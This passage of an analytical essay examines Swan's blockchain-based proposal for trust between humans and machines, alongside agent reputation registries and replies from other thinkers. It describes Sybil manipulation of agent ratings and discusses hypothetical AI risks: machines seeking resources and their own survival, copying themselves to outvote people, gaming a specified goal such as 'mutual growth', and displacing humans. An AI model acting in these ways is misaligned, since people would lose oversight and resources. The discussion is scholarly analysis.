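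Unlike Swan's networks, these registries do not block anyone. Ethereum will confirm a badly rated agent's transactions like any others, and clients decide whether to look at the ratings. The designers also acknowledge that registration is little evidence of benevolence. They write in a revision of the proposal, Ethereum's *ERC-8004*, that it "cannot cryptographically guarantee that advertised capabilities are functional and non-malicious". They add that Sybil attacks, in which one operator creates many false identities, can still inflate the reputation of fake agents.

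Such attacks now appear routine. For *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026), Xiong, Li and colleagues collected every registration and rating on three blockchains up to 13 May 2026.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid registration file and a listed service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Reviewers flagged as Sybils | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
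| Rated agents with no feedback left once flagged reviews are removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of moving an agent's score past 90 | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

Xiong and colleagues found the Sybils by tracing the account that first sent money to each reviewer and flagging reviewers with a common source. A shared source does not prove fraud, since a company might fund accounts for real customers. But the largest groups also reviewed many agents one after another, reusing the same scores and labels, which looks more like automation than independent reviewing.

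The registry's rules make ratings easy to manipulate. Owners aren't allowed to rate their own agents, but they can open another account and do it from there. Reviewers don't have to show that they ever dealt with the agent, and at least 98.7% of the ratings on each blockchain came with no evidence of a payment or a task. The registry's built-in summary is a plain average of ratings that can take almost any value. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and a single rating of about −155,000 would have brought its score down to zero.

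In the illustration, a new identity had to cost about 44 to deter a gain of 50. On Base, a rating that lifts the typical agent past the threshold costs about a quarter of a cent. The median agent had received $0.70 in payments, 259 times as much. These are small sums, and Xiong and colleagues did not show that false ratings had caused anyone to lose money. They recommend tying each rating to a verifiable transaction and making influence more expensive as the stakes rise.

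Even honest ratings may describe a different agent from the one a client deals with. Singh notes that an owner can sell an agent's identity along with its reputation, and that a model update can change how the agent behaves. In the online discussion of *ERC-8004*, an AI developer objected that the identity does not record which language model the agent uses.

Zhang and colleagues tried to limit the damage from false identities. In their AgentValve system, agents extend limited credit to other agents, and a payment goes through only if a path of these credit links has enough unused credit to cover it. If honest agents extend a total of 20 in credit to a dishonest group, they can have at most 20 at risk at any one time, however many identities the group creates. A bad review permanently uses up the credit behind a payment.

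AgentValve is closer to Swan's proposal than ERC-8004 is, because it refuses payments to recipients without enough standing. It also limits how much an agent can gain at once, since a large enough gain can outweigh the threat of exclusion. The limit held in tests with up to 10,000 false identities, and approving a common payment cost between $0.04 and $0.21. However, the system is a prototype that depends on an initial set of trusted participants, and it limits only financial losses.

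Swan's idea of peers vouching for each other also has a counterpart in *ERC-8107*, another Ethereum proposal. It lets an agent endorse others or refuse to rely on them, and the agent's refusal overrides other agents' endorsements in its own decisions. This means no single group judges for everyone, though a dishonest group could still endorse its own members.

Other projects focus on identifying who is behind an agent. Agent Name Service's *Verifiable identity for AI agents* presents a draft system that links agents to internet domain names and certificates. Vint Cerf, one of the internet's pioneers, joined a project to build a lasting identity layer for agents, according to Constantin's *Vint Cerf wants to give AI agents an identity* (2026). In *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, Flanagan (2026) reports that the problem came up repeatedly at a recent meeting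 of the Internet Engineering Task Force, a standards body, and asks what identification will mean for the people on whose behalf agents act.

Tying agents to people would make new identities harder to obtain and would partly answer Schneier's objection, since courts can fine or imprison a person. But it would give up some of what attracted Swan to blockchains, which was that the parties would not need to know each other. Schneier also expected the link between a machine and the person controlling it to weaken as machines became more autonomous.

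## Equal treatment, shared growth and the other contributors' answers

### Shared aims above enforcement

Swan thinks blockchains build trust at the lower of two levels, which consists of smart contracts and treaties that "attempt to enforce morality". The higher level consists of frameworks in which people and machines share objectives. These would require "a mindset shift" in which people stop seeing relations between humans and machines as friendly or unfriendly and instead treat all entities equally, on common ground "for the most important shared parameters, like growth".

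A blockchain already treats everyone equally in a limited sense, because the nodes that check Ana's payment apply the same rules to her as to the translator. Swan wants more than this but doesn't say what. She doesn't mention votes, property rights or legal protections, and "all entities" would include the corporations on her list. On a modest reading, she means that a machine's growth should matter as much as a person's.

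Swan changed this passage when she adapted the essay for her blog, futurememes, in the same month. There she asks people not to see the relations as "oppositional", replacing the essay's "friendly or unfriendly". The new word is easier to defend because she is only asking people not to assume a conflict from the start. "Friendly AI" refers to what a machine will do to people, and nobody can sensibly stop asking about that.

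The blog version omits the essay's call to treat all entities equally and refers instead to a frame that "aligns entities". It also changes "maybe mutual growth" to "personal, mutual, and collective growth", which is a stronger claim without the "maybe". Swan may simply have been shortening the essay.

Swan did not use the new framing consistently. In her December 2015 magazine article, she again distinguished good machines from malicious ones, though she may only have been reusing her 2014 text.

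### Individuation

Swan places all entities on one "spectrum of capacity for individuation", or ability to grow. She doesn't say where she got the term "individuation", but her other work suggests it came from the French philosopher Gilbert Simondon. Five months before the essay, in *Personhood and Subjectivation in Simondon and Heidegger* (2014), she used his theory to ask what might count as a person beyond the human. In a phrase close to the essay's, she wrote that subjects "exist on a spectrum of capacity for action" that includes animals, human persons and possibly various future persons. She also contributed the article "Digital Simondon: The collective individuation of man and machine" to *Platforms for the new*, a journal issue on Simondon and media studies edited by Wark and Sutherland.

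In the 2014 paper, individuation is a process that subjects "participate in but do not cause", and it is not tied to any one kind of subject. In the essay, it becomes an ability that each entity has to a greater or lesser degree.

That makes the spectrum harder to reconcile with equality. A machine that could learn any language in a day would presumably rank high, and a person with dementia would rank low. Swan surely doesn't mean that the machine deserves better treatment, and most legal systems give people equal rights despite large differences in ability. But she needs a reason for equality other than the spectrum, and she doesn't offer one. Kelly's objection to ranking a parrot, a dolphin and an octopus in a single order also applies here.

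### Would machines want to grow?

If machines have different values from people, they might not care about growth. Swan answers that the most important thing about thinking, for humans and machines alike, is that it "leads to ideation, progress, and growth". But even if thinking produces these things, the thinker may not want them.

The philosopher Noga Arikha (2015) held that machines have no social lives and will continue to "evolve according to our needs". If so, people want machines to grow, but the machines have no stake in it. Hillis took the opposite view and wrote that "it is in the nature of intelligence to grow", as knowledge does. He predicted power-hungry machines in the next paragraph of his essay.

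Jessica Tracy and Kristin Laurin, who study psychology and organisational behaviour, described how a desire for growth could arise. If machines one day control their own access to electricity and bandwidth and are responsible for their own survival, they argued, the machines that last will be those with a goal of increasing their own efficiency or productivity, much as genes that reproduce persist. Omohundro's instrumental subgoals lead to a similar desire without selection, because more resources help with almost any goal.

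Both arguments give machines a reason to want their own growth, but not the growth of others. A shared aim can lead to competition, as when two companies bid for the same plot of land. Tracy and Laurin expected their machines to compete for limited resources, and expected those that formed alliances to do best. This gives Swan some support, since competition would lead to cooperation. But the alliances they describe are between machines, and would include only people who had something to offer.

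Whether growth causes conflict depends on what is growing. If the translator learns Portuguese and teaches Ana some, neither has less of it, but electricity used by one party is unavailable to another. Suppose a town and a machine share a supply of 100 megawatts, of which the town uses 60 and the machine 20. Each year the supply grows by 10% and the machine's needs double. After one year the machine takes 40 of 110 megawatts, which leaves 70, so the town can grow as well. After two years it takes 80 of 121, which leaves the town with 41, about a third less than it started with.

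In an answer that MIRI excerpts, the roboticist Joshua Bongard considered machines told to "survive, reproduce, and improve the best way possible", an instruction close to Swan's shared aim. He thought they would teach us the most about the different ways entities can think, but would probably leave humans "a very short window of time" to learn it.

### Counting entities that can be copied

Equal treatment is fairly clear among people because it is clear how many people there are, but a program can copy itself in minutes. If 100 people and one machine have a vote each, the machine can make 100 copies of itself and outvote all the people, 101 to 100. The modest reading of Swan's proposal has the same problem. If each entity's growth counts equally, the growth of those 101 machines matters more than the growth of all 100 people.

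This resembles the false identities on the agent registries, but better identity checks would not solve it, because the copies really exist. Making copies share the original's vote would remove the advantage, but it would treat machines and people differently, because parents don't have to share their vote with their grown children.

Tracy and Laurin explain why another remedy, counting minds instead of copies, might not work either. Machines could read each other's hardware and software directly, which people can't do, so one machine could come to know another as directly as it knows itself.

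Tracy and Laurin asked whether two computers that are permanently connected and share everything are still two computers. If machines have selves, those selves might be collective, more like an ant colony than a crowd of people.

The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich, also in MIRI's selection, would limit copying by restricting the resources that a system can pass on. He listed four steps towards an intelligence explosion, in which machines design ever better machines. A system has to run experiments, discover simplifying structures, design new computing methods, and then give its "offspring" autonomy and resources. He thought only the last step was dangerous. Engineers already restrict resources in this way when they test new devices. The precaution is sensible, but few people would accept a similar limit on their own children, so it also departs from equal treatment.

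### Common ground between different values

Swan's best reply is that shared aims don't require identical values. She expects digital intelligences to have "different value systems and cultures" and asks for common ground only on the most important points. For example, Ana wants a letter she can read and the translator wants coins, so the trade benefits both. If the translator also improves with practice and Ana can do business in more countries, both have grown, even if they don't agree on what growth is for.

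Other contributors give reasons why machines might choose such arrangements. In MIRI's excerpts, Dirk Helbing expects intelligent machines to learn that cooperation is good and that diversity helps innovation. Alexander Wissner-Gross argues that a machine seeking to keep its options open would avoid destructive acts because they are hard to reverse. For safety, he also suggests designing machines to maximise humanity's freedom of action instead of their own.

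These reasons apply only while a machine benefits from cooperating with people. A machine that could achieve its goals without them would need another reason to consider them. In *The Value Loading Problem*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2015), a co-founder of MIRI, argued that its designers may have to provide one. He wanted much the same future as Swan. He imagined an intergalactic civilisation of "diverse, marvelously strange intelligences", most of them happy most of the time, and did not think that silicon-based minds should serve carbon-based ones forever.

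Yudkowsky's doubt is about how to reach this diverse civilisation. In 1739, the philosopher David Hume observed that writers slip from claims about what is to claims about what ought to be. Yudkowsky applied this to machines, arguing that a machine's beliefs about the world don't determine its preferences. For any mind that prefers the diverse civilisation to a universe full of paperclips, a slightly different mind could have the opposite preference without being less intelligent or less well informed. To get such a civilisation, people may need to give the first sufficiently advanced AI a goal that specifies it.

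Swan's argument about growth has the gap that Hume noticed. A machine could understand that people want to grow and still not care. Clark's prediction that machines will learn our ethical labels doesn't close this gap, because a machine could use the word "good" exactly as we do while pursuing something else.

Designers also can't simply write the goal into an AI. Yudkowsky described an AI that learns from examples of smiling people. At first it makes people smile, so the method seems to work. Once it is intelligent enough to invent molecular nanotechnology, it fills the universe with tiny molecular smiley faces. "Mutual growth" would be at least as hard to specify. If designers measured it by the number of exchanges between people and machines, a system could raise the score with millions of pointless exchanges. Yudkowsky thought that people might have to specify the goal correctly on the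 first try, and in 2015 he knew of no full solution even in principle.

Swan and Yudkowsky differ most over how power will be distributed. Yudkowsky's argument is about an agent so capable that what it wants "is probably what will happen", while Swan pictures many kinds of intelligence that have to deal with each other. The AI researcher Joscha Bach, whom MIRI also excerpts, expected many specialised systems to appear before any general, self-improving one, and thought that people could adapt to them. But if the change came in an instant, he added, it would matter only who had the first system. Swan's trust-building would have time to work if the change were gradual, but after a sudden change the outcome would depend on the goals of a single machine.

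Even if the change is gradual, people may not end up in a strong position. Swan asks humans to change their mindset, but if machines become much more powerful than us, their attitude toward us will matter more than ours toward them.

### Diversity, symbiosis and unequal minds

The psychologist Stephen Kosslyn made a more practical case for different kinds of machine in *Another Kind of Diversity*. He distinguished "Close AIs", which think more or less as we do, from "Far AIs", which think in ways we can't fathom. Close AIs might ask why they exist, as people do, and find a purpose in improving the human race. Some might measure their own success by ours, which would be mutual growth in Swan's sense.

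Far AIs would help indirectly. Kosslyn proposed putting some in strange places, such as the surface of the moon or the bottom of an ocean trench, and letting them educate themselves without human contact. If they came up with the same mathematical concepts as we did, that would be evidence that mathematics exists independently of our needs. The test would work only if their designers had not built human mathematics into them, which is hard to ensure in a machine that runs on a computer.

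Kosslyn argues for a variety of intelligences, but not for treating them equally. He wants Far AIs because observing them would be useful to us, and he would let them develop freely only "with appropriate safeguards on their disposition towards humans". Designing those safeguards is a version of the problem that Yudkowsky thought nobody knew how to solve.

Draves based his optimism on the history of life. When complex cells, multicellular organisms and brains appeared, he wrote, the old system remained and the new one worked with it. He expected humans and computers to merge in the same way. He asked people to accept the machine as part of themselves and to meet change "with love instead of fear".

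His precedents show that something new can build on something old without replacing it, but not that the partners are equal, since a cell in an animal's body has little control over what the animal does. Tim O'Reilly's answer, which MIRI also excerpted, makes the inequality explicit by suggesting that humans might be to a global AI what gut microbes are to us. We would die without our microbes, but they don't decide what we do.

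A blogger at Afflictor replied to Swan with a different precedent. Several other human species once lived alongside *Homo sapiens*, and all are now extinct, the Neanderthals last. Of these extinctions, the blogger wrote that "perhaps we didn't even do it on purpose". The blogger thought that large differences in intelligence, whether between people and machines or between enhanced and unenhanced people, might lead to something similar, and doubted that Swan's trust-building models would prevent it.

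The comparison is loose. Researchers still disagree about why the Neanderthals died out, many people alive today carry some of their DNA, and neither group had contracts, courts or anything like the institutions that Swan proposes. But the blogger makes a good point about intention. A much more capable group can displace another without hostility, simply by using the land and food that both need. Swan is therefore right that sorting machines into friendly and unfriendly misses something, but here it misses a danger from machines that aren't hostile.

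### How Swan's answer compares with the rest

Kumon and Hagi (2016), two researchers at NIRA, a Japanese policy institute, tried to measure what the contributors thought as a group. In *AIをどう見るか* ("How should we see AI?"), they classified all 192 contributors by what kind of AI they had in mind, whether they thought it was feasible, whether they thought its effects would be good, and what they thought people should do about it. The research team divided up the essays, coded them, and settled the results over several meetings. They counted people with more than one field once for each field, which made 219 entries.

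Of these, 35% were optimistic about AI's effects, 24% neutral and 13% pessimistic. The rest were classed as "other", which included essays that did not address the question. On what to do, 34% favoured promoting AI and 31% favoured caution. Kumon and Hagi also counted how often each combination of the four answers occurred.

| Kind of AI | Feasible? | Effects | Response | Entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
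| Narrow | Yes | Optimistic | Promote | 19 (8.7%) |
| Human-level | Yes | Optimistic | Promote | 16 (7.3%) |
| Human-level | Yes | Neutral | Caution | 8 (3.7%) |
| Superhuman | Yes | Optimistic | Promote | 6 (2.7%) |
| Superhuman | Yes | Neutral | Caution | 5 (2.3%) |
| Human-level | Neutral | Neutral | Caution | 5 (2.3%) |

Swan's entry is one of the 16 in the second row of the table. She gave the most common answer to each question taken separately, but only about one entry in fourteen had that combination of answers. The six combinations in the table cover 27% of all entries.

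The classification fits her essay poorly. Kumon and Hagi did not check their coding with the contributors, and where an essay did not address a question, they judged from the context. Under feasibility, their summary of Swan mentions accommodating different intelligences and building trust with blockchains, but neither is a prediction that thinking machines will arrive. They also report her as saying that machine thinking is completely different from human thinking, but she wrote that it "could be quite different".

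A scale from narrow to superhuman measures how capable a machine is, but Swan wrote about how many kinds of intelligence there might be. She is therefore grouped with Clark, who doubted that machine minds would be alien, and Omohundro, who expected machines to seek resources whatever their origin. Kelly, whose view of possible minds is closest to hers, is in the superhuman group.

The coding is more informative about the contributors as a whole. Those who had superhuman AI in mind were more likely to favour caution (44% did). AI specialists and people from the technology business tended to be more positive than the others. Kumon and Hagi warned against deciding policy by majority opinion, because AI's effects could be irreversible and the contributors most worried about them, including Bostrom and Rees, were a minority.
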